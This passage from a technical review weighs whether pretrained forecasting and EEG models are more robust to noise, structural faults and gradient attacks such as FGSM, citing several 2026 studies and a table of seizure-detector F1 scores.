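The main argument that pretrained models could be more robust is that they were trained on many kinds of signal and may have learned to ignore meaningless detail. Their features would then change less when the input changes slightly.

Some results for random noise fit this argument. *EIDOS* (2026) introduces a forecaster that learns by predicting its own internal features instead of only the raw values. With added Gaussian noise of 0.8 standard deviations, the forecaster's error rose by 32%, compared with 51% for Chronos-2 and 55% for Moirai2. Chronos-2 was still more accurate than EIDOS on clean data and at all but the highest noise levels. All three models are pretrained, so the comparison suggests that the pretraining method matters, but it doesn't show whether pretraining itself helps.

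*Beyond Accuracy* (Širca, Alimardani and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained EEG models with a 3,400-parameter EEGNet trained from scratch, under noise about three times as powerful as the signal. BrainOmni, a pretrained model with 38 million parameters, lost 6.3 points of balanced accuracy, while every other model lost between 11.9 and 20.1. But BrainOmni lost the most when the researchers set randomly chosen channels to zero, so its advantage was specific to noise.

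A classifier's resistance to noise is weak evidence that it will resist attacks. In Cong and colleagues' tests on motor imagery, Gaussian noise lowered the frozen LaBraM classifier's score by less than half a point, while the attack lowered it by 24 points.

Pretraining may also make a model depend on patterns that an attacker can break. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 forecasters on series with structural faults, such as disrupted cycles or channels that no longer move together. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the most accurate on clean data but had the three highest average errors on faulty data. Their absolute errors were also the highest, so the result isn't just an effect of dividing by a small clean error. The paper suggests that the models rely on patterns learned in pretraining and can't adjust when a series departs from them. The faults were not adversarial, and the study did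 not test classifiers.

Size alone does not clearly protect a model from attack. In *RobustSeiz*, Mohammadi and Zarei (2026) attacked four seizure detectors with FGSM, using each detector's own gradients. None of the detectors was a foundation model. The largest perturbation budget was a tenth of each channel's standard deviation. The table gives F1 scores on recordings from Temple University Hospital.

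| Detector | Parameters | Unaltered | Worst result under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 1,649 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| EEGWaveNet | about 229,000 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| EventNet | 1.66 million | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| SeizureTransformer | 44.1 million | 0.62 | 0.07 |

The largest detector has about 27,000 times as many parameters as the smallest but did almost as badly. EEGWaveNet's performance dropped the least, but it started from a lower score, and Mohammadi and Zarei suspect gradient masking because it decides by a vote of five networks. In attacks meant to hide seizures from SeizureTransformer, a perturbation budget of 0.05 did more damage than 0.10, so the single step at 0.10 was probably too large. An iterative attack could change how the detectors rank in robustness, but it wouldn't make SeizureTransformer robust.

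These detectors differ in design and training data as well as size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pretraining. A cleaner comparison would train two copies of one architecture on the same task, one starting from pretrained weights and the other from random weights, and attack each using its own gradients. Zare made a similar comparison of performance without attacks, using REVE as a frozen encoder. The pretrained version did better than a random one at detecting seizures (0.793 against 0.691, where 0.5 is chance) but worse at classifying dementia (0.570 against 0.667). No one appears to have published the same comparison under attack.
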